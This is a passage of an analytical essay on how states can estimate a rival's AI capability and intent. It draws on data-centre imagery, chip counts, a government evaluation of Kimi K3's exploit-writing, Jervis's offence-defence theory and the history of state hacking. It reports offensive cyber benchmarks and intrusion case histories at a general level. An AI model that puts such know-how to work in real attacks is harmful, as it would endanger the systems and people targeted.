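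Such a range is precise enough for only some comparisons. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but the range is far too wide to rank the three. It is narrow enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate for Horinger and about eight times the top of its range.

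Satellite images can also reveal exaggerated claims about a data center's capacity. In January 2026, the owner of Colossus 2 announced that it was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. According to 3DTested, satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 megawatts.

### Chips that the count misses

A rival that knows how many chips a country has made or bought can estimate its total computing capacity without finding every data center. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, of which Horinger used about 11 percent. The rest must be elsewhere, but they still count toward the national total. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

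The total can still be badly wrong if a large purchase stays secret. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies, the silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of American export rules. RAND estimates that they are equivalent to about 1 million H100s, or roughly twelve Horingers.

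Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says researchers have a reasonably good idea of how much computing hardware China produces and acquires, but not of how much it uses through foreign cloud services. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the South China Morning Post, nevertheless gives a figure of about 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. All the 910C chips sold by March would come to about 690,000. If the rental figure is roughly right, the least visible part of China's supply is larger than the part analysts have studied most closely. An observer with satellite images would find the buildings that house the rented chips but count them as another country's capacity.

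Analysts don't agree on what to count, either. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, which sells such data, finds over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, a ratio of about 2.3 to one. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American advantage in computing capacity at roughly seven to one.

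The two ratios may both be right. A count in gigawatts can include data centres that hold no AI chips, and better chips provide more computing power per megawatt. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a site in Nebraska with 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or about 840 per megawatt. A comparison by electricity alone would make China look considerably stronger than a comparison by chips.

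The same entry on Omaha shows how little a building reveals about its use. Epoch had American regulatory filings as well as satellite images, and it still marked the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". The problem is worse for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing capacity unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

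### From chips to models

Suppose a rival has counted the chips correctly and wants to know what models they could produce. California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations of training compute as a threshold in their laws on frontier AI. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. If Horinger's chips ran at 40 percent of their peak and all worked on one model, reaching the threshold would take

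10²⁶ / (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds

or about 36 days. Across the whole confidence interval, the answer ranges from three weeks to about twelve. This is a generous calculation, since it takes a lot of engineering to make so many chips work together, but even a run twice as long would be practical.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 that it trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability and that outside estimates of the models' training compute were typically too high. Ethan Mollick had earlier made the same mistake about Claude Sonnet 3.7. Willison (2025) quotes the correction Mollick added to an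 article after Anthropic told him it was not a 10²⁶ model.

Horinger has a fourteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, but that is enough chips to train a model with as much compute as went into most of this year's Claude models. Satellite images can't show whether Huawei or its customers know how to make a model as good.

A government that overestimates how much compute a strong model took will also overestimate how much a rival needs to match it. It will then underestimate the danger from a rival with few chips, rather than assume the worst.

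According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, Kaplan considers computing capacity perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, making training data and later stages of training. But Kaplan also thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on a single training run. A count of a country's chips is therefore a better guide to how much research it can do, and how many copies of a model it can run, than to how good its best model is.

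Companies have also begun to publish pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first, main stage of training, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's figures in reply to OpenAI, which had published its own the month before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

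A rival should be careful about inferring capability from these loss figures. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index because of later stages of training. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them and scored only 137. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss usually means a model is at least fairly capable but doesn't show the upper limit of what it can do, which is what worst-case planners want to know. Each company also measures loss on its own data, so the two sets of figures don't show who is ahead.

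### Testing Kimi K3

When a model is available, a government can test it directly instead of relying on indirect evidence. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called it probably the most capable Chinese model and said Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable.

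One week after the release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks. Each task presents a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets towards using it to take over a machine. The top American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

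The American models and K3 differed most at the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached this stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never reached it. If the tasks were a random sample of such flaws, K3's true success rate would very probably be below 7 percent.

The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, in a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network by itself. However, the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

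These results don't prove that Moonshot exaggerated. Its claim was about general performance, whereas the governments tested only hacking, and a model that is poor at exploits can still be excellent at office work. The institutes call their results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. But a gap of 44 points is still informative for a government worried about cyberattack.

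The test also shows that the United States can examine Chinese models more closely than China can examine American ones. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. A Chinese institute that bought ordinary access would run into the safeguards and get lower scores. Moonshot published K3's weights a few days after the assessment, so American engineers can now train the model further to look for latent capability, which Chinese engineers cannot do with the closed American models.

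Politics can delay a government's use of evidence it already has. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled Washington in early 2025, within a week of its release. The results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. People outside the government therefore had no access to a completed test of R1's capabilities, even though the model's weights were public.

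### What distillation does to a score

Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, which took its developer a great deal of research and computing power to build. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that Chinese companies are rapidly closing the gap by distilling models without permission. Anthropic competes with those companies and was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so it had an interest in that explanation.

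K3's uneven results are fairly consistent with distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why the model did so poorly on exploits. If so, the likely reason is that safeguards on American models block many requests for working attacks, leaving few examples to copy. But the results would look much the same if Moonshot had spent little effort on hacking.

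A model that learned to write exploits by imitation can still write them, so the origin of a skill makes no difference to a rival's military planners today. It does matter for forecasting. In 1909 the British cared about Germany's shipyards as well as its finished ships, because the yards would determine what Germany could build next. A benchmark score, like a count of finished ships, measures only what exists now. The same score could come from a Chinese developer's own research, in which case the developer may soon go further, or mostly from copying other models' outputs, in which case it may stall when the supply of new outputs stops.

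A developer that learns from rivals' released models through distillation will tend to trail them by the time it takes to copy, so part of the measured lag depends on when American companies release their models. A company might widen the American lead by holding back its best model, even if neither country's research had changed.

### Six months, or seven to one

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said at Harvard in October 2026 that the United States led by about six months in frontier AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A month later, Wang put the lead at six to nine months. Other estimates use different units.

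| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | Frontier AI as a whole | About 6 months |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | Models from the leading laboratories | 6 to 9 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, with Shen | Exploit writing, K3 against the top American models | 76 percent to 32 |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | Computing capacity | About 7 to 1 |
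| Everlyn and colleagues | Data-centre power | About 2.3 to 1 |
| Somala and Bye | Computing capacity produced, Nvidia against Huawei | About 25 to 1 |

A lead in months is roughly the gap in score divided by the leader's monthly progress:

lead in months = G / r

where G is the gap in points and r is the number of points the leader gains each month. On Anthropic's in-house index, its best released model rose from 169.9 in June 2026 to 179.4 in November, or about 1.9 points a month. At that pace, a rival 11 points behind is about six months behind. If the leader had been improving half as fast, the same 11 points would be nearly a year. A lead can therefore shrink in months while it stays the same in points, just because everyone is moving faster.

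Estimates of the American lead also depend on which skill is measured. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) summarises an AISI analysis which found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models had narrowed during 2026. That gap measures the American lead only to the extent that the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Sullivan's estimate of six months is an overall judgement that may cover skills where China is nearly level and others, like exploit writing, where it is much further behind.

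### Models that stay inside the company

Nearly all these comparisons use released models. Anthropic's disclosure also included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports their scores on the in-house index. The September model scored 181.8, higher than any Claude model released by early December. The table compares the other two with the best released model of the same month.

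| Month in 2026 | Best released Claude model | Internal model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| November | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

At 1.9 points a month, the November difference equals about three and a half months of progress, more than half of Sullivan's estimate of the American lead. A rival could not have corrected for this by adding a standard allowance, because the hidden part grew almost sixfold in three months. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than its best public one.

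The rest of the world knows about these unreleased models only because two companies chose to disclose them. A six-month lead over Chinese developers in released models might actually be nine or ten months if those developers have nothing similar in reserve, but it is still about six if they are holding back just as much. A company or an army could also train a published model further on secret data, and the new version would not require a new building or appear in any public ranking.

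During the missile gap, the Americans could watch Soviet missile tests but could not see how many missiles the factories produced. With AI, the data centers are easy to see, but a developer can test its best model without other states observing it. The naval scare is a closer match, since the British estimated the size of the German fleet from Krupp's workshops and guessed too high. An observer could likewise overestimate a rival's AI capability from its data centers, or underestimate it if the rival has found a way to get more out of the same chips.

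Satellite photographs eventually settled whether the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. More photographs of data centres will help states estimate how many chips a rival has, but they won't show whether the model running on those chips is the one already on sale or one that is three months more advanced.

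## Telling defensive from offensive and civilian from military AI

Even if a government knew exactly how good a rival's best model was, it would still have to work out what the rival wanted it for. People often confuse the question of whether a weapon suits attack or defence with the question of whether a technology is in military or civilian use. A coastal fort, for example, is military but defensive. When a bank asks a firm to break into its computers to find weak points, the firm uses an attacker's methods for a civilian purpose.

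### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Geography and technology mostly determine which has the advantage. Oceans and mountains help the defender, as trenches and machine guns did in the First World War.

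The advantage affects arms races through cost. Suppose one state adds $100 million of arms, and its rival must add a fraction k of that to be as safe as before. If the first state then reacts in the same proportion, and so on, the total in millions of dollars is

100 × (1 + k + k² + …)

If k is 0.5, each increase is half the last and the two states together spend $200 million. If k is 1.2, each response is bigger than the one before and the race does not end on its own. Jervis argues that when defence has the advantage, the responses shrink until the two sides settle down.

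The advantage also matters in a crisis. If whoever strikes first gains a great deal, a frightened state has a reason to attack at once, even if it wanted peace.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| Offensive and defensive forces look different | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

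In the doubly dangerous world, offensive and defensive forces look alike and offence has the advantage. A peaceful state has to buy the same arms as an aggressor, and attacking is the best way to protect what it has. If forces look alike but defence has the advantage, new arms add more to their owner's security than they take from the rival's. The rival can't infer intentions from the type of weapon, but it can learn something from how much the owner spends. Jervis thinks this second case describes most of history, because fortresses usually came with mobile armies that could support an attack.

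When offensive and defensive forces look different and attack has the advantage, a peaceful state can buy defensive arms and wait, since an aggressor would have to build offensive arms first. The peaceful state still has to watch closely, and if attack is much cheaper than defence, it may strike first anyway. In the doubly stable world, where the forces look different and defence has the advantage, only aggressors have a reason to buy offensive arms, so buying them reveals their intentions.

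Before 1914, European leaders believed that attack had a large advantage, so they behaved as if they lived in Jervis's doubly dangerous world. Jervis argues that if they had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the doubly stable one, and Germany could have made itself safe with strong defences. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that, for most of the period, nobody could have told offensive forces from defensive ones in Europe. Those governments acted on what they believed about a technology they had not yet tried in a major war, and most governments are in that position with AI.

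### Weapons that serve both purposes

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the interwar disarmament talks, objected that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Tanks led the German attack through the Ardennes in 1940, but a well-placed French reserve of tanks could have cut it off. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit enemy planes that come within range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Even forts can help an aggressor by protecting one border while its army crosses another.

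Jervis accepts most of this, but replies that some weapons can still be clearly defensive or clearly offensive, even if the line between the two is blurred. A purely defensive weapon keeps an enemy out and cannot enter the enemy's land. Forts and fixed guns meet this test, and so does Russia's use of a broader railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder to supply an army across the border in either direction. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

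For mixed cases, one can ask which side would need the weapon if the other had none. France would have needed tanks only if Germany had them, but Germany would have needed them regardless, because they offered its only chance of breaking through the French lines.

The mobility test is useless for AI because anyone can send a file across a border. Surprise and need are more promising tests, at least for software that finds security flaws.

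### When treaties fail

Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI, that a rival must know whether a stock of chips is for military use before it can sensibly ask whether the chips are offensive or defensive.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) offers the fullest theory of how the difficulty of telling military from civilian technology affects arms control. An arms treaty has to let each side see enough to catch cheating without exposing its other secrets. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and they learn more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated, meaning widely used across a state's armed forces and civilian economy.

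Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so the study covers 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970. Few obstacles to a treaty | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Treaties work with limited inspection or none |
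| Military use hard to recognise | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Inspection must go deep, but states can often tolerate it | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones since 2006. Treaties almost always fail |

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from civilian space rockets between the 1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans demanded inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos on isolated ranges, while space rockets had grown larger and left from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and SALT became possible. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the problem of telling the two apart disappeared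 mainly because the rockets themselves had changed.

Civilian and military spacecraft can be hard to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe call the last cell of their table the "dead zone". Inspectors would have to look closely to catch cheating there, and close inspection of a technology that a country uses everywhere would reveal far more than the treaty covers. Of the five cases, only biotechnology led to an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

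Five cases is a small sample, and the researchers who proposed the theory also scored the technologies. One of the five is the motor vehicle. Armies and civilians have both used it for over a century, and no one has treated a rival's lorry factories as a leading cause of war. Being in the dead zone seems to predict trouble with treaties better than it predicts danger.

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) considers AI unusual because it both spreads widely and has great potential for destruction. On this view, railways spread widely but could not destroy anything, while nuclear technology could destroy a great deal but stayed largely under government control. This somewhat understates the military importance of railways. Jervis notes that they changed what armies could attack and defend so much that they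 occupied many diplomats and spies in the late nineteenth century.

AI was not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out components and enabling technologies, although a quick scoring put semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone. They reasoned that states gain little from limiting these technologies, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it was, because the lack of treaties would have counted in its favor. They still expect the theory to apply to AI and predict that attempts at international control will fail. By their own reasoning, such a failure would support the theory only if states had much to gain from a treaty.

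### Data centre, model and weapon

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a survey of military systems, argues that AI is an enabling technology and that people should judge particular systems instead of "AI" as a whole. Observers should do the same when working out what a rival is doing. Vaynman and Volpe use four signs to judge how easily observers can distinguish a technology's civilian and military uses: its appearance, its development, its deployment, and how fast its owners could convert it from civilian to military use. The table gives rough scores for three layers of AI, where "poor" means that an observer can learn little from the sign.

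| Sign | Data centre | Trained model | Fielded weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Poor: the same chips, power and cooling serve either use | Poor: it is a file | Good for warships and missiles, poor for small drones |
| Development path | Poor: the same suppliers and builders | Poor, unless the observer can see military training data | Good: special hardware and weapons tests |
| Deployment pattern | Fair: a military base stands out, a rented cloud does not | Poor: it runs out of sight | Good: bases, crews and exercises |
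| Speed of conversion | Poor: operators only have to load different software | Poor: little or no further training | Good where it needs new hardware, poor for small drones |

Hickey gives similar scores, rating algorithms very low, computing power low to medium and hardware high. A data centre that models the climate can also run simulations for military planners.

Hickey expects the civil–military line to blur further as models become more general. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. The best clue to a model's purpose is probably the data that engineers use to train it further after its initial training. The initial data is a vast general collection, whereas further training on labelled satellite pictures of missile launchers would suggest a military purpose. But a rival would have to get hold of that data, and further training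 is cheap enough that a civilian model could become a military one within a month.

A weapon's purpose is much easier to judge than an AI system's, because hardware limits what the weapon can do. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported deploying it in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would do little against Russian missiles and was plainly meant for Iranian ones. More general software could make a weapon's purpose harder to judge, though it would not extend an interceptor's range.

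Small drones are the main exception. Vaynman and Volpe date the change to 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial drone licence. In the same year, federal agencies converted the Predator, a military drone, for civilian disaster relief by removing its weapons and advanced sensors, though someone could presumably reinstall them.

Observers can tell roughly how much computing a country has from its data centres, but not what the computing is for. They can see what a missile battery is for without knowing how good its software is. If a country keeps a model secret, they may not be able to learn either its purpose or its quality.

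How much the civil–military line matters depends on how far civilian progress turns into military strength. Hickey expresses this as a ratio,

y / x

where x is the percentage improvement in civilian ability and y is the military improvement that results. If a model becomes 20 percent better at office work and this makes an army 2 percent more effective, the ratio is 0.1, and a rival can watch the civilian progress fairly calmly. In 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for most military work. For hacking, the ratio is probably close to 1.

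### Software that finds security flaws

A security flaw is a software mistake that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. Finding the flaw is the first step towards both repairing it and breaking in. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of Nmap, a free program that both attackers and defenders use to scan networks for weak points.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the model's skill at security resulted directly from its general ability to understand and modify complex software, so a developer that wanted only a better programming assistant might have built a model with much the same skill.

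Anthropic first gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic limited access largely because the same model could turn flaws into working attacks. A rival that measured this skill perfectly would still not have known whether the model's owner meant to repair systems or break into them.

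What people do with a software flaw after finding it makes their purpose clearer. They can report it to the software's maker, who can repair it for everyone, or keep it secret as a weapon that works only while the target is unaware. By Jervis's test of surprise, the secret flaw is offensive and the published repair is defensive. The test of need is less useful, because a peaceful country would want flaw-finding software to protect itself from criminals even if no rival had any.

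A government that reports a hundred software flaws for repair shows rivals that some of its work is defensive, but they cannot see whether it has kept another ten secret. Keeping flaws secret puts its own citizens at risk if they run the same software, since anyone else who finds the flaws can use them too.

Unlike a warship, a published software repair can also make a rival state more secure. Much of the world runs the same browsers and operating systems, so a repair that protects American computers can protect Chinese ones as well. But it protects only those who install it, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that the time for dealing with a disclosed flaw has shrunk to days in some cases.

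Whether AI favours the attacker or the defender in computer security is still unclear. The same report describes a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which AI found 77 percent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61 percent. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. If a defender had a 61 percent chance of repairing each of ten independent flaws, the chance of repairing all ten would be below 1 percent. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender has a chance to notice each one. An intruder with a 20 percent risk of detection at each of ten steps would get through unnoticed about one time in nine.

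Speed matters as well as skill. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers who multiply while defenders look for flaws and repair them. In one version, the defenders keep control only if

a < d and a < r

where a is the growth rate of attacker activity, d is the rate at which defenders discover flaws and r is the effective rate at which they repair them. Suppose a is 1, d is 1.4 and r is 1.2. If AI doubles all three, the defenders stay in control. If it triples attack and repair but only doubles discovery, a becomes 3 and d only 2.8, and they lose control even though they are better at everything than before. Anthropic reports the opposite bottleneck in practice: its partners now find flaws faster than people can check, disclose and repair them.

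According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the balance between offense and defense depends partly on who can access models, which research gets funded and what standards apply. A hospital or power company may have to wait for proof that an AI tool is reliable before using it, while an attacker can use it straight away. In Jervis's terms, flaw-finding AI is a case where offensive and defensive forces look alike, and nobody yet knows whether offense or defense has the advantage.

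### If strength were known exactly

A perfect measure of capability would help with only part of the security dilemma. The earlier condition for a state to hold back can be rewritten as

p > L / (G + L)

where p is again the probability that the rival also holds back, G the gain from shared restraint and L the harm of holding back alone. If G is 1 and L is 4, the state needs to be more than 80 percent sure of its rival. Suppose a reliable test then shows that the rival's AI is weaker than feared, and L falls to 1. Now 50 percent is enough. The test has made restraint easier, but the state still has to estimate p, and no benchmark measures that.

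At the London naval conference of 1930, exact figures known to both sides made the threat to Japan easier to see. Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans offered 60. American naval officers even agreed with the Japanese that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its own waters. Jervis quotes a Japanese spokesman who said the American insistence on 60 percent looked like an attempt to keep open the possibility of attack.

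The exact number also hardly matters for some forces. One side's submarine missiles cannot destroy the other side's submarines at sea, so Jervis argues that each side can build as many as it likes without forcing the other to respond. If so, a rival could miscount the missiles badly and still be safe. The argument assumes that governments don't treat the totals as a sign of resolve, though they sometimes do.

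A country's military strength can still be evidence of its purpose when observers know how much it needs for defence. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defensive reasons. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms.

It would be hard to challenge a country on why it needs so much AI, because even a peaceful country could always use more. Hospitals, factories and laboratories can all benefit from better models, so a state that wanted only to get richer might build as much AI as one preparing for war.

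## The cybersecurity dilemma as a precedent

Governments have broken into each other's computer networks since at least the 1990s, mostly in secret. Rivals cannot count a state's hacking capabilities or easily classify them as offensive or defensive. If opacity by itself pushed states towards conflict, there should be signs of it in the history of these intrusions.

Buchanan (2017) argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that hacking produces a severe form of the security dilemma. Two states that intend no harm but distrust each other will often find it prudent to hack each other's systems.

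### Why a peaceful state breaks in

Lawfare describes the argument as resting on three pillars. The first is that a state has to break in early if it wants the option of a serious cyberattack later. An attack on a computer network usually needs months of work inside that network, whereas engineers can build a missile at home and choose its target afterwards. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) gives the example of the blackout that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015. Investigators concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance, more than their tools or expertise. Iranian hackers also spent months inside the networks of the oil company Saudi Aramco before they attacked. Flooding a website with traffic needs no such preparation, but it does little harm.

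The second pillar is that breaking into another state's networks also helps with defence. Buchanan's main example comes from a document that Edward Snowden leaked. In the mid-2000s the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying, gave the name BYZANTINE HADES to Chinese intrusions into American networks, and BYZANTINE CANDOR to one group of the intruders. The agency's defenders asked its hackers to help them learn more about this group. The hackers broke into machines that the group used as relay points and watched the group work. They then broke into five of the computers from which the group launched its operations.

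There they found the source code of new Chinese tools and information about future targets, including biographies of White House officials. The NSA could feed such information into an automated system that protected American networks, and by 2011 this system was blocking 28 major categories of threat. In one case the defenders anticipated and stopped a BYZANTINE HADES attempt against four senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

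The third pillar is that the victim cannot tell why the intruder came. If Chinese operators had found the Americans inside those five computers, they could not have known whether the Americans meant to watch the machines or wreck them. Buchanan compares such an intrusion to stationing troops in a rival's territory to give warning of an attack, which might improve a country's defences but would still be an invasion. States tolerate spying much more readily than invasion, but a hacker who breaks in to read files can often use the same access to delete them.

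A victim can look for clues to an intruder's purpose. Spies have less reason to be in the control system of a power station than in a foreign ministry's email. A burst of messages between the intruder and its hidden code might mean that an attack is near, or that the intruder is copying more files. None of these signs is conclusive, and the purpose can change without leaving a trace. There is some evidence that the hackers behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine began as spies. The intruder can't easily reassure the victim either, because admitting where it is would help the victim remove it.

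The BYZANTINE CANDOR case is good evidence of a defensive motive, but it doesn't show how China reacted. American reactions to intrusions are better documented. In 1998, during tension with Iraq, intruders broke into the American military's logistics and communications networks. A senior general feared that they could disrupt a deployment, and several parts of the government prepared to respond before investigators traced the break-in to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. Russian hackers entered unclassified American networks in 1998 and 1999, and the deputy defense secretary told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The Americans hacked back into Russian computers to learn more. They were alarmed and answered one intrusion with another, much as Buchanan's theory predicts, but nobody used force.

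### Why nobody can count cyber weapons

A cyber weapon can lose its value as soon as the target learns of it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, point out that Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A flaw unknown to the software's maker can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it is worth almost nothing once it is public.

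A cyberweapon's value also depends on its target. Stuxnet's makers designed it for particular Iranian equipment, so it would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges. An inventory listing Stuxnet would therefore mean very little to any country except Iran.

Even the owner may not know how much of its arsenal still works. Suppose a state has secret access to 50 foreign networks, and each month there is a 5 percent chance that any one of them shuts it out, perhaps through a routine update. After a year the number left would be about

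50 × 0.95¹² ≈ 27

A rival that obtained the original list would overestimate the force by nearly half the list's length. The owner could check some of the 50 more easily than the rival, but would not know whether an attack would succeed until it tried.

### Secret weapons make poor threats

Soviet leaders lost little by parading nuclear missiles through Red Square, because knowing about a missile does not help anyone stop it. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this openness helped to keep the peace, since each side could judge roughly how much damage a war would do. By contrast, if a state describes a cyber threat in enough detail to be believed, the target can repair the weakness, but a vague threat is hard to tell from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are much more useful for winning a conflict than for warning an adversary.

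Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about hacking into the systems that control nuclear weapons. Suppose one state secretly disables part of its rival's nuclear force. It now expects to win a confrontation but can't reveal why. The rival believes that its deterrent still works, so it refuses to back down. Optimism on both sides then leads to war, as in the scenario that Rendall and colleagues describe for AI, without either government having to assume the worst. Gartzke and Lindsay even think that a victim that discovered the damage might compromise, because it would learn that it was weaker than it had believed.

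Secrecy may not be the only reason cyber threats are weak. In wargames described in War on the Rocks, players were less likely to change course after a cyber threat than after a nuclear one, apparently because they saw the punishment differently, not because they doubted the other side could carry it out.

States do sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that the choice depends mainly on whether the state has other ways to do the same job and how easily its rival could respond. Their examples come mostly from the Cold War.

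| | Rival could fix the weakness quickly | Rival would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | Conceal. The United States allegedly had a programme, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet military command, and did not reveal it | Depends on the case |
| Owner has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal. The United States published intercepted Soviet radio messages after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 |

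In an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that the United States could track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s but kept this secret because it expected the Soviets to counter the tracking if they learned of it. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy revealed the secret, and the Soviets then built missiles of much longer range and kept their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered part of the ability, and admirals discussed it openly in Congress because they were now confident that Soviet shipyards could not build truly quiet submarines soon, even if Moscow understood the problem.

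Long thinks such disclosures work best in peacetime, when they can influence what a rival builds. In a crisis, a rival might back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft, letting the Soviets learn that the aircraft were hard to detect while feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes adds that too much secrecy can make a weapon less effective, because crews who never practise with it under realistic conditions may use it badly.

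### The record since 2000

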